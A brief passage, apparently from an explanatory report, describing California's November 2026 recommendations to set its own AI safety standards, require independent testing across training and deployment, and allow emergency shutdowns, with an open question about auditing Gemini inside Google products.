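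On 18 November, the state went further in a set of recommendations, summarized in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself, so Google would have to meet rules it hadn't written. The state would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not law, and the state would still have to decide whether its auditors may inspect Gemini inside Search and Workspace or only the model that Google DeepMind hands over.
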